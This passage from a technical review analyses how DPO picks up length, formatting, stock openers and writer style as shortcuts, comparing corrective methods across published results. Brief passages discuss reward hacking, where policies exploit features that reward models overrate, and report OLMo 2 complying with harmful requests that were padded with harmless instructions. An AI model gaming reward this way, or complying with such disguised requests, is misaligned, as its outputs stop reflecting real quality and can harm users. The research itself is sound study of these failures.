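Because of this pattern, a developer who tests the model on held-out preference pairs would see almost no sign of a length bias. The pattern also suggests that DPO may not be safe from a failure seen in RLHF, where the policy can drift towards new text that the reward model overrates. DPO has been argued to avoid this failure because it scores no new text during training, but the trained policy still has an implicit reward for responses unlike any in its pairs, and its users see those responses.

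Part of the contrast would appear even if the policy had no preference for length. Averaged over the policy's own samples, the implicit reward equals β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model. This divergence is a sum of expected contributions from each token, none of them negative, so once training has changed the policy, its longer samples tend to have a higher implicit reward. This isn't true of text from other sources. The correlation also appeared in models that Park and colleagues trained with a length correction, whose answers grew much less. The doubling of output length is therefore stronger evidence of a length bias than the 30–46% figure.

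### Correcting the loss for length

For their correction, Park and colleagues subtracted a penalty of α per token from the reward in the RLHF objective and repeated the derivation of DPO. The result, often called R-DPO, is

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{R\text{-}DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(m+\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)$$

The added term penalises length despite its plus sign because it attributes part of each preference to length, which leaves the policy less to learn from pairs with a longer chosen response. With α at 0.01, a chosen response 100 tokens longer than the rejected one adds 1.0 inside the brackets and lowers the pair's starting weight from 0.50 to 0.27. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73.

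At the same β, the length correction made answers much shorter without a statistically significant change in win rate. Raising β to 0.5 also shortened them, but it kept the policy close to the reference model in every other respect too. When Park and colleagues compared models with answers of similar length, those trained with the correction and a smaller β had win rates nearly 20% higher on HH and nearly 15% higher on TL;DR. After two epochs on HH, the corrected model also beat the uncorrected one, with answers about half as long.

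The effect was much smaller on UltraFeedback, the dataset of scored answers from 17 models. Park and colleagues trained Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter Microsoft model, and measured its answers on MT-Bench. The answers had an average length of 252 before DPO, 276 after it and 269 with the correction. So DPO does not always double the length of a model's answers, and the two human-labelled datasets may be an extreme case because their responses are so short.

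Other remedies change how DPO sums log-ratios over tokens. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, proposed SamPO, which counts the same number of tokens from each response. If the chosen response has 400 tokens and the rejected one 100, SamPO picks 100 of the 400 at random and sums only their log-ratios for the chosen response. Lu and colleagues considered averaging instead, but objected that it smooths away the variation between tokens. They report improvements of 5–12% over DPO and less verbose answers.

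*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) introduces LD-DPO, which keeps every token but gives less weight to the extra ones in the longer response. It counts both responses in full up to the length of the shorter one, then multiplies the log-probability of each later token by a constant α between 0 and 1. An α of 1 gives ordinary DPO, and an α of 0 ignores the extra tokens. Liu and colleagues justify the method with the same argument from derivatives as Yan and colleagues. The argument has the same weakness here, but the weighting doesn't depend on it.

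Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, divide by length and drop the reference model:

$$r_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Their loss also subtracts a target γ from the difference in reward. Without a reference model, the loss needs the division by length because nothing else offsets the lower total log-probability of a long response. When Meng and colleagues removed the division on one Mistral model, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9% and its answers became 26% longer, with long repetitive passages.

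Liu and colleagues ran all these methods on the same models. The table gives their AlpacaEval 2 results for Llama 3 8B. The "Base" model had received only SFT on chat data, while Meta had already trained the "Instruct" model extensively. The second column shows how much margin each method gives the pair of 400-token and 100-token responses when every token gains 0.01.

| Method | Margin from equal gains | Base: tokens | Base: win rate | Instruct: tokens | Instruct: win rate |
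|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 167 | 8.4% | 326 | 38.3% |
| DPO | 0.30 | 235 | 12.6% | 393 | 40.2% |
| R-DPO | 0.30, plus a fixed offset | 155 | 12.2% | 318 | 41.1% |
| SimPO | 0 | 194 | 10.0% | 374 | 39.1% |
| SamPO | 0 on average | 200 | 14.6% | 368 | 40.8% |
| LD-DPO | 0.15 (α = 0.5) | 144 | 16.8% | 308 | 44.0% |

Liu and colleagues report that LD-DPO cut length by 10–40% compared with DPO. Based on their token counts, the cuts on AlpacaEval 2 ranged from 8% to 39% across their six models. R-DPO shortened answers nearly as much on both Llama models, so LD-DPO's main advantage over R-DPO in this comparison is its higher win rate.

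That advantage is less certain than it appears in the table. Liu and colleagues tried ten values of α for LD-DPO but only one setting each for R-DPO and SimPO. Their α for R-DPO was 0.05, so a chosen response 100 tokens longer than the rejected one starts with a weight of 0.007. In their tests, SimPO did worse than DPO on both Llama models. But Meng and colleagues, who tuned every method, found SimPO about four points ahead of DPO on each. The two groups also used different batch sizes and judges, so tuning may not fully explain the difference.

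Removing the reward for length also doesn't guarantee short answers. In Meng and colleagues' tests, SimPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were longer than DPO's for three of four models, by up to 26%. LD-DPO also didn't work best with the surplus tokens removed completely. For Llama 3 Instruct, the best α was 0.5, and win rates fell when α was lower. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the later part of a long response contains information about quality.

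Another of their tests complicates the account of DPO rewarding long chosen responses. Applying the discount to the chosen responses alone made Llama 3 Instruct's answers 41 tokens shorter than with DPO, and applying it to the rejected responses alone made them 42 tokens shorter. The second result is unexpected. Lowering the probability of a long rejected response should encourage shorter answers, so discounting its surplus tokens should make answers longer. Liu and colleagues suggest that the discount redirects training towards the shorter chosen response. This may happen through the gradient weight. With the discount, the policy gains less margin from the rejected response's surplus tokens, so the pair keeps its weight for longer and the policy goes on learning from the short chosen response.

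### Whether the bias comes from the loss or the pairs

Lu and colleagues argue that DPO depends on length through its formula as well as through the data. To isolate the formula's effect, they took two sets of 27,000 UltraFeedback pairs, one where the chosen response was always longer and one where it was always shorter. They report that DPO overestimates rewards on the first set and underestimates them on the second. Because both sets were built with a length gap, the experiment shows how the loss responds to such a gap, but not whether it would create a bias without one.

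Meng and colleagues report a more informative test in an appendix. They kept DPO's reference model but divided each log-ratio by the length of its response, and tried this on two Mistral models. They trained Mistral-Base on UltraFeedback's existing pairs, which are off-policy, and Mistral-Instruct on on-policy pairs. To make the on-policy pairs, the model wrote five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and PairRM, a small ranking model, picked the best and the worst. They also trained two Llama 3 models on the same two kinds of data but did not try length-normalised DPO on them. The table also shows how much plain DPO lengthened the models' answers on AlpacaEval 2, calculated from the lengths reported in the paper.

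| Model | Writer of both responses | Change in length after DPO | Win rate: DPO | Win rate: normalised DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | Other models | +62% | 15.1% | 21.0% |
| Mistral-Instruct | The model itself | +8% | 26.8% | 21.7% |
| Llama-3-Base | Other models | +46% | – | – |
| Llama-3-Instruct | The model itself | −2% | – | – |

Normalisation improved results by 5.9 points on the off-policy pairs but worsened them by 5.1 on the on-policy ones. According to Meng and colleagues, the existing UltraFeedback pairs have a strong length bias, while the chosen and rejected responses that Mistral-Instruct wrote were of similar length. This is consistent with the results, because summing over tokens magnifies any length gap in the pairs. When there is no gap to magnify, dividing by length only changes how much each token counts.

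The starting models also differ, which weakens the comparison. The Base models wrote short answers before DPO, so their answers had more room to grow, whereas the Instruct models already wrote long ones. Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3 Instruct on UltraFeedback's own pairs, and its answers grew by 21%, from 326 to 393 tokens. When the model was instead trained on pairs of its own responses, its answers became 2% shorter. Other training details varied between the two studies, but both started from the same model, so its existing verbosity can't explain the difference.

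The evidence therefore points to the pairs as the main source of the bias. Preferred responses can be longer than rejected ones because the better writers in a pool also write more, or because the judge favours long answers. On-policy sampling removes only the first cause. When Meng and colleagues replaced PairRM with a stronger reward model to rank Llama-3-Instruct's samples, DPO made the model's answers 4% longer instead of 2% shorter. The change is small, but it came from how the samples were ranked, not from which model wrote them.

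### On-policy pairs with a length rule

*CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used a selection rule that favoured longer final answers. The project adapted two Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, to Cantonese. SFT had damaged the models' habit of reasoning before they answered, so the team used DPO to restore it. Each model wrote four responses to each prompt, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored them. The ranking combined these scores with the language of the reasoning and the lengths of the reasoning and the response. The chosen response also had to have a longer final answer than the rejected one. If the top-ranked response did not, the next-best eligible response replaced it.

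DPO restored the reasoning, and the average score on a set of Cantonese and Hong Kong benchmarks rose from 49.0 to 59.2 for the smaller model and from 61.9 to 64.2 for the larger. But the models became worse at following the instruction in the system prompt to answer the multiple-choice questions with only a letter. The share of answers that were just a letter fell from 99% before SFT to 70% after SFT and 10% after DPO.

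These percentages measure compliance with the format, not accuracy, and 29 points of the fall came before DPO began. The effect on measured accuracy was smaller. On 84 questions about Hong Kong law, the larger model's score fell from 89.3% to 77.4%, and 29 of its responses did not start with an option letter. A score of 77.4% means 65 correct answers, but only 55 responses began with a letter, so at least ten of the 29 that didn't must have been marked correct.

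Cheng and colleagues blame the selection procedure, which favoured length and did not reward following instructions. This is plausible because a single-letter response could never be chosen over an answer that was at least as long. Favouring length also conflicted with the judge's scores. Half the samples came from a prompt that asked for extremely detailed answers, but for the 8-billion-parameter model, Gemini's scores favoured the sample from the plain prompt in 54% of comparisons and the detailed one in only 20%.

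## Format and discourse markers as shortcuts

Lists, bold text and stock openings can act as surface shortcuts, as length can. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) studied length and six other features: bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and affirmative openings such as "Sure". For each of the six, they took 200 responses with the feature and removed it, creating minimal pairs, which differ only in that feature. Judges and reward models then chose between the two versions in each pair.

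An unbiased judge would choose each version about half the time. Counting ties as half, GPT-4 Turbo favoured bold text in 90% of pairs, lists in 76% and affirmative openings in 89%. Reward models varied more. ArmoRM, for example, favoured bold text in 98% of pairs but affirmative openings in only 29%.

### How a preference for formatting reaches the policy

Zhang and colleagues then created such a bias on purpose. They took UltraFeedback pairs with clearly different scores, removed any with bold text or lists, and added a few minimal pairs in which the formatted version was chosen. They trained reward models on this data and tested them on other minimal pairs.

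| Share of added pairs | Bold version preferred | List version preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so about 100 added pairs were enough to create a strong preference for lists, and about 500 for bold text. But minimal pairs have an unusually strong effect, because the two responses have the same content and a reward model can only fit the label by scoring the format. The rest of the data also contained no formatted responses that were rejected. In an ordinary dataset, 0.7% of pairs favouring lists would probably have a smaller effect.

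Zhang and colleagues tested whether the bias would spread to a policy by sampling five responses per prompt from it, ranking them with a reward model, and running DPO on the best and worst. Llama 3 8B Instruct already used a lot of formatting, and DPO made it use more with all four reward models, including the one trained without bold text or lists.

They repeated the experiment with a reward model biased towards both features, starting from a Llama 3 8B model that had received only SFT and almost never used bold text. Offline DPO used 60,000 prompts at once. Iterative DPO used the same number over three rounds, with new samples and a new reference model each time. The last row of the table shows an earlier model from the RLHFlow project, which two of the same researchers had worked on. It started from the same SFT model but used a reward model trained on a larger mix of existing preference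 data.

| Model | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| RLHFlow iterative DPO | 41.5% | 48.7% | 31.3% |

The policy wrote every response in Zhang and colleagues' DPO pairs, so differences between writers can't explain the increase in formatting. The ranking favoured formatted responses, and DPO amplified the difference. RLHFlow's model used even more bold text, although nobody had planted a bias in its data.

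After one round on 20,000 prompts, the iterative model had about as much formatting as the offline model had after all 60,000. Zhang and colleagues attribute the further growth in later rounds to fresh sampling, which turns up more responses that the reward model scores too highly. But replacing the reference model each round also lets the policy drift further from its starting point, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

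Some of the gain in win rate may also come from formatting, because GPT-4 favours bold text and the length correction doesn't adjust for it. Between SFT and iterative DPO, the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 76.9 to 80.5, while scores on harder mathematics and on coding changed by less than a point.

### Tracing bold text back to training pairs

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, instead started from changes in a trained model and looked for the pairs responsible. They studied OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers released its 378,341 DPO pairs. The developers had sampled answers from a pool of 20 models, used GPT-4o to grade them, and paired the top-graded answer with another chosen at random, as in Zephyr.

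The method compares two differences. For a test prompt p, let r₀ be the answer from the SFT model and r₁ the answer after DPO. Xiao and Aranguri feed both answers through the SFT model and average its internal activations, the numbers its layers compute, over the tokens of each answer. They do the same for the chosen and rejected responses in a training pair d:

$$v_{\text{behaviour}}=\bar a(p,r_1)-\bar a(p,r_0),\qquad v_d=\bar a(x_d,y_w)-\bar a(x_d,y_l)$$

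The pair's score is the cosine similarity between these two vectors. A high score means that the chosen response differs from the rejected one in much the same way as the new answer differs from the old, as represented in the SFT model. Clustering the scores for many prompts and pairs reveals groups of related changes without anyone specifying them in advance.

One cluster involved bold titles. To check it, Xiao and Aranguri counted the markers that turn bold text on and off in answers to 500 user prompts. The average rose from about 1.1 markers per answer before DPO to 6.1 afterwards. Each bold phrase needs two markers, so this is a rise from about half a bold phrase per answer to about three. In one of the matching training pairs, the prompt asked for a "minimalist tone", but the chosen response had a bold title and bold headings.

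Another cluster involved greetings. Replies to 16 short greetings grew from about 20 tokens to 34 after DPO. The model originally answered "hello" by greeting the user and asking how it could help. After training, it added a sentence inviting questions on any topic. In a matching training pair, a user asks whether the model speaks Spanish. Both responses say yes and offer help, but the chosen one continues for four more sentences.

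These counts show that formatting and length changed during DPO. The evidence that the matching pairs caused the change is weaker, because Xiao and Aranguri tested causation only for a different behaviour. OLMo 2 sometimes complied with harmful requests if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a word limit. Removing the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs and retraining reduced harmful responses from 7.6% to 2.9%, while removing 30,000 random pairs reduced them only to 6.7%. The method can therefore find pairs that affect behaviour, but nobody retrained the model without the bold-text or greeting pairs.

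Xiao and Aranguri also removed every pair containing a response from any of the four source models most over-represented among the high-scoring pairs. This cut the harmful rate to 2.3% without a measurable loss in mathematics. Removing a different four models, chosen using a language model's toxicity ratings, cut it to 3.0%. Both results suggest that the choice of source models affected the behaviour, although Xiao and Aranguri did not try removing four models at random.

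### Openers and connectives

The evidence on discourse markers is much thinner, and most of it concerns openers. In Zhang and colleagues' count of human votes from Chatbot Arena, 7.3% of preferred responses had an affirmative opening, compared with 6.5% of the others. In UltraFeedback, affirmative openings were less common in chosen responses (10.9%) than in rejected ones (11.7%).

These differences are small, but with β at 0.1, the tenth power in Pan and colleagues' formula would magnify them. If openers were unrelated to everything else in a response, a policy that used them 7% of the time would use them about 22% of the time after training on the Arena data and 3% after training on UltraFeedback. Real training changes the rate less than this, but whether it rises or falls depends on the dataset, so DPO doesn't necessarily make a model say "Sure" more often.

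Zephyr, which was trained on UltraFeedback, fits that prediction. In Zhang and colleagues' minimal pairs, its implicit reward was higher for the version with the affirmative opening only 21% of the time. This is weak support, because exclamation marks were also slightly less common in UltraFeedback's chosen responses, yet the version with them had the higher implicit reward in 72% of pairs. Zhang and colleagues also report two different figures for Zephyr's preference for lists, 50% and 82%. They did not count how often any model used affirmative openings before and after DPO.

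A short literature search found no measurement of connectives such as "however" under DPO. The closest evidence is about rater preferences. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) reports that raters favour "rather than" in three preference datasets, most strongly in two rated by people. UltraFeedback's GPT-4 judge showed no preference. The effects were modest, and the analysis controlled only for length. In minimal pairs, all four reward models tested scored a sentence higher with its "rather than" clause than without it. The clause can add information, so this preference may not be purely about style.

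In an experiment reported in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), participants preferred text with more of the words that human feedback had probably promoted, by 52.4% to 47.6%. The preference reversed for items containing "nuanced". *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines a habit of correcting a phrase for emphasis. It acknowledges that attributing this habit to preference training is an inference, because the study did not compare models before and after that training.

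Connectives can also be part of the reasoning. *Oops, Wait* (2026) found that words such as "wait" and "therefore" were associated with correct answers in reasoning models. A word count can't distinguish a policy that writes "wait" when correcting a mistake from one that has learned the shortcut of writing it without checking its work.

### How style identifies the writer

Stylistic habits that are weak clues individually can together identify a writer almost perfectly. *Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined a benchmark in which a judge reads two descriptions of the emotions in a video and predicts which one people preferred. Seven models wrote the descriptions, and a simple classifier that used only word frequencies identified the right model 99.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing. The models were probably easier to recognise than they would be in a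 varied chat dataset, because all the descriptions addressed the same kind of task.

The writer's identity was useful because writers' win rates ranged from 32% to 79%. Always choosing the writer with the better record matched people's preferences in 66% of the 1,625 pairs. A small regression given only the writers' names and the descriptions' lengths scored 65.8 on a measure of accuracy, while a 7-billion-parameter judge that also had the video and audio scored 66.8. When people preferred the writer with the worse record, trained judges still chose the one with the better record 63% to 80% of the time.

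Yang and colleagues audited preference judges and did not train a policy with DPO. But a similar shortcut is possible in DPO datasets that combine responses from several writers, including UltraFeedback and the OLMo 2 data. If one writer's responses are usually preferred, the policy can widen the margin on many pairs by learning that writer's habits. The next section gives a formula for how well such a habit predicts the label.

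More data and larger models may reduce this reliance on style. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained preference models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, question-and-answer sites where users vote on answers. As the models and the amount of data grew, the models' predictions tended to correlate less with which answer was longer and which had more markdown.

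Early in training, the models were 82% accurate when the preferred answer was longer, but only 57% accurate when it was shorter. Accuracy then rose gradually when the preferred answer was shorter and stayed about the same when it was longer. So the models first learned the shortcut of preferring longer answers, and learned the exceptions later. A DPO run on 60,000 pairs uses 0.4% as much data as Wang and colleagues' largest run, and may end while the policy still relies mainly on the shortcut.

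Even the largest models relied on style more than the human votes justified. Making a model larger also can't remove a link between style and preference that exists in the labels, because using that link improves the model's predictions. Yang and colleagues tested three judges without training them on the benchmark, and the two stronger ones followed the writer's record more often than the weakest.

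### When formatting is part of quality

Readers may prefer a list because it makes an answer easier to use. A recipe with numbered steps is usually better than the same recipe in one paragraph, and a policy that learns to number the steps has improved. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) accept this point for reward models in *DynaCF*, arguing that a well-formatted chosen response does no harm if the model still prefers it without the formatting.

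The test rewrites the chosen response to neutralise its format, length or tone while keeping its content, and leaves the rejected response alone. If the margin changes greatly or the preference reverses, the reward model was relying on presentation. Pairs where this happened got less weight during training. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where surface cues are a poor guide to the better answer, a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0%, which is still only chance level. Accuracy on easy pairs hardly changed.

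An experimenter can run a fuller version of the test on a DPO policy by varying content and format independently. For the question about stale bread, the experimenter writes the correct explanation (starch) and the wrong one (drying out), each as plain text and as a list. The implicit rewards below are invented for illustration.

| Explanation | Plain | List |
|---|---|---|
| Starch | 0.4 | 1.3 |
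| Drying out | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Here the right explanation adds 0.3 and the list format adds 0.9, so a wrong explanation in a list scores 0.6 higher than the right one in plain text. An ordinary pair doesn't reveal this if the chosen response is a correct list and the rejected one is a wrong explanation in plain text. Its margin is 1.2, which looks like a success.

People can then compare the plain and list versions of the correct answer to show how much they value the list. If 60% prefer the list, its value under the Bradley–Terry model is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. The policy's reward of 0.9 for the list implies that 71% would prefer it, so about half of that reward is excess. Repeating the test on a recipe would show whether the policy rewards lists more where they help. The experimenter should also count lists in the policy's own answers, because implicit rewards on prepared text don't show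 how often the policy will write lists.

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4, acting as a judge, failed a similar test. It ranked one solution to a trigonometry problem above another for being slightly more rigorous. When they added bold text to the weaker solution and changed nothing else, GPT-4 ranked that solution first.

They also tried to remove the preference for formatting from a reward model. Deleting every pair with bold text or lists discarded 57% of the data and reduced accuracy. They got better results by training separate scores for quality and format, penalising any correlation between the quality score and the amount of formatting, and then discarding the format score. The model's preference for bold text fell from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little loss of accuracy on any part of the benchmark. But the benchmark excluded pairs where only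 one response had the formatting, so it couldn't show whether the model had lost a useful preference for formatting.

When Yang and colleagues used a similar method to remove the influence of length and the writer's record, the remaining score was close to chance. They caution that the method may also have removed real differences in quality. If the best writer in a dataset also has a distinctive style, style and quality are correlated, and no adjustment to the same pairs can fully separate them. Experimenters can separate them by using minimal pairs, which differ in style but not in content.

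## Pairs written by one strong and one weak model

A developer can do without a judge by having a large model write every chosen response and a small model write every rejected one. But because the label then always depends on which model wrote the response, the model being trained can learn to favour any feature that distinguishes the large model's responses, even one unrelated to quality.

### The delta learning hypothesis

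Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that pairs written by a stronger and a weaker model can improve a policy even if both models are weaker than the policy. The chosen response may be no better than what the policy already writes, in which case SFT on it won't help. According to the hypothesis, preference training can still improve the policy beyond the quality of the chosen response, because the policy learns from the difference in quality between the two responses (the delta).

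This is plausible under Pan and colleagues' formula, in which the ideal policy depends on the ratio between the two models' probabilities, not on how good either model is. However, they conclude that the quality of the chosen response matters most.

Geng and colleagues first tested the idea on a countable feature, the number of bold section headings in an answer. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on responses with fixed numbers of headings, then counted the headings in its answers to new prompts.

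| Training | Headings in chosen response | Headings in rejected response | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |

The model already wrote about six headings per response, so SFT on responses with two or three reduced the number, as expected. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings over two raised it to 81 and turned nearly every word into a heading, although no response in the training data had more than three. Geng and colleagues had defined a better response as one with more headings, so this was a success by their definition, but it also shows how far DPO can exaggerate a small difference in style.

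On ordinary benchmarks the gains were much smaller. Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model that roughly matched or beat Llama 3.2 3B, then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the rest. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.5 with DPO and fell to 56.1 with SFT on the chosen responses. In another test, the chosen responses came from the 8B model itself and the rejected ones from a 3B Llama model, so the chosen responses were no better than what the 8B model could already write. The average rose by 0.4 points with these pairs and fell by 0.7 with the labels reversed.

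In the largest test, Geng and colleagues simplified the recipe for Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model. Tülu 3's developers had collected responses, many from much larger models, to 271,000 prompts, and scoring them with GPT-4o cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting checkpoint, but took every chosen response from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The resulting model matched Tülu 3 on a set of 11 benchmarks, and generating the training responses took about 6% as much computing. They found that as long as the chosen responses weren't much worse than the policy's own, the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses mattered most.

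### Olmo 3's preference data

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a much wider gap between the two models. For the reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, each of 200,000 prompts had a chosen response from Qwen3-32B and a rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B. Both models wrote out their reasoning before answering. The usual method of judging responses from a large pool was less practical because few open models reveal their reasoning. The table gives the average score on ten benchmarks, and the individual scores on three of them, for a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model.

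| Model | Average | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (coding) | IFEval (instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, chosen writer | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, rejected writer | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| + more SFT, on the chosen responses | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| + DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

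This is not a strict test of the hypothesis, because Qwen3-32B is far stronger than the 7B policy. But training the policy to copy Qwen3-32B's responses lowered its score on all ten benchmarks, while training it to prefer them to a weak model's responses raised the average. The Olmo team suspects that the earlier SFT data already contained better examples than Qwen3-32B's. DPO also gave a better starting point for reinforcement learning, after which the average was 74.1 with DPO and 71.9 without it, each in a single run.

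The ordinary chat version, Olmo 3 Instruct, used 125,000 pairs from the two Qwen3 models (not reasoning aloud), 125,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 picked from the responses of a pool of 23 models, and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations. The Olmo team found that the first two kinds of data had complementary benefits.

### How well a single feature predicts the label

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, are more sceptical. They ask how well someone could guess the label from one feature, such as a numbered list, without reading the answers. Suppose the chosen writer uses the feature in a fraction p_c of its responses and the rejected writer in a fraction p_r. The guesser picks the response that has the feature, and tosses a coin if both have it or neither does. If the models write independently, the guess is right with probability

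$$\mathrm{Acc}_f = p_c(1-p_r) + \tfrac12\big[p_c p_r + (1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big]$$

The first term covers pairs where only the chosen response has the feature, and the second covers ties. Multiplying out, the products p_c p_r cancel and leave ½ + ½(p_c − p_r). If the rejected writer uses the feature more often, the guesser reverses the rule, so in general

$$\mathrm{Acc}_f = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\lvert p_c - p_r\rvert$$

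If the strong model writes a list in 90% of its responses and the weak model in 20%, and the strong model's response is always chosen, then only the chosen response has a list in 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of pairs. The responses tie in another 26%, where both or neither have a list. A rule that picks the response with a list, and guesses at random on ties, has an accuracy of 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change this accuracy.

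The assumption of independence is unnecessary. The accuracy equals one half plus half the difference between the probability that only the chosen response has the feature and the probability that only the rejected one does. This difference is always p_c − p_r.

Only the chosen response has a list in 72% of pairs, and only the rejected response has one in 2%, so when just one response has a list, it is the chosen one 36 times out of 37. A policy that learned only to favour lists would minimise its loss with a margin of log 36, or about 3.6, on the pairs where only the chosen response has a list. The gradient weight of those pairs would fall from 0.5 to 0.03, so they would then teach the policy little about what makes an answer good. In practice the policy learns several differences at once, and the formula doesn't determine which it learns first.

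An average over the whole dataset can also hide a shortcut. Suppose the strong model uses lists for 90% of mathematics prompts and 20% of coding prompts, while the weak model uses them for 20% and 90%. With equal numbers of each prompt type, both models use lists 55% of the time, and predicting the preferred response from list use alone has an overall accuracy of 0.5. The accuracy rises to 0.85 if the prediction favours lists in mathematics and responses without lists in code, and a policy can easily tell the two subjects apart.

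For a pool of writers, Curci and colleagues average the signed gap p_c − p_r over the pairs. If the gap is +0.7 in half the pairs and −0.5 in the other half, the average is 0.1 and the accuracy is only 0.55. The gaps cancel completely only if the feature is unrelated to quality, and Curci and colleagues acknowledge that length may be related to it.

### Single pairs against a judged pool

To test this, Curci and colleagues took the preference dataset for OLMo 2 1B, which contains responses from many models, judged by a language model. They kept the prompts but replaced the responses with those of one larger and one smaller model from the same family, always labelling the larger model's response as preferred. They used a length-normalised loss throughout.

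The table shows how often the chosen response was longer, the median length difference in characters, and the average change in benchmark scores after DPO. The prompts were designed for OLMo2-1B-SFT, which was tested on four benchmarks. The last column averages the published results for four chat models (Qwen2 1.5B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen1.5 4B and Mistral 7B) on seven benchmarks.

| Chosen / rejected writer | Chosen longer | Median difference | OLMo2-1B-SFT | Four chat models |
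|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many models, with a judge | 55.3% | +64 | +4.80 | +2.54 |
| Qwen3 4B / 0.6B | 81.7% | +510 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3 32B / 0.6B | 81.5% | +524 | +0.67 | +0.13 |
| Gemma 2 27B / 9B | 87.0% | +723 | −0.53 | +0.52 |
| OLMo 2 7B / 1B | 47.7% | 0 | −0.88 | +0.46 |
| OLMo 2 32B / 1B | 43.8% | −8 | −0.44 | +0.95 |

OLMo2-1B-SFT gained 4.80 points from the judged pool and lost 0.14 on average from the five single pairs. The other models usually did better on the judged pool too, but Mistral 7B gained 0.80 from the Gemma pair and only 0.52 from the judged pool. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the OLMo 2 pairs have almost no length gap and fell well short of the judged pool.

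Curci and colleagues therefore looked at style. In responses to GSM8K's school mathematics problems, they recorded 11 features other than length, such as bold text, bullet points and a row of hash marks before the answer. They then used a simple classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones by these features. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly picked chosen response above a randomly picked rejected one, was 83% on one pair of writers and 100% on another. Guessing would give 50%. One of the two was an OLMo 2 pair with little length bias, and they picked the other to show how extreme the problem can get.

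These scores show that a shortcut was available, but not that the policy used it. Mathematics answers also have unusually distinctive layouts, and the comparison doesn't include a score for the original judged data. Some of the features may even reflect quality. If a prompt asks for the answer after a row of hash marks and only the stronger model puts it there, the policy should learn that difference.

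During training, reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward, differed by about 27% between the two kinds of data. It was higher for single pairs, whose benchmark results were worse. Curci and colleagues take this as a sign of reward hacking because, they argue, the difference in quality was the same in both settings. But they had replaced the responses, which could have changed that difference. Accuracy may have been higher for single pairs because Qwen3-32B's answers are much easier to tell from a 0.6B model's than the best answer in a pool is from the next best. A judge's mistakes also make labels harder to fit.

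### Adding writers without a judge

If the problem comes from having only two models write the responses, using more models should help even without a judge. Curci and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first mixed seven of the models from the single pairs, with three always writing chosen responses and four always writing rejected ones. They then ranked nine models in three tiers by benchmark score and drew each pair from two different tiers. The table gives the average change in points.

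| Model trained | Single pairs, average | Seven writers | Nine writers | Judged pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Nine writers beat the average single pair for three of the four models but remained well below the judged pool. The largest improvements were on IFEval, where Qwen1.5 4B gained 9.1 points, though it lost 3.1 on GSM8K. The nine-writer set included new models, so diversity wasn't the only thing that changed. Mixing seven of the original writers, a cleaner test of diversity, helped by only about a quarter of a point on average.

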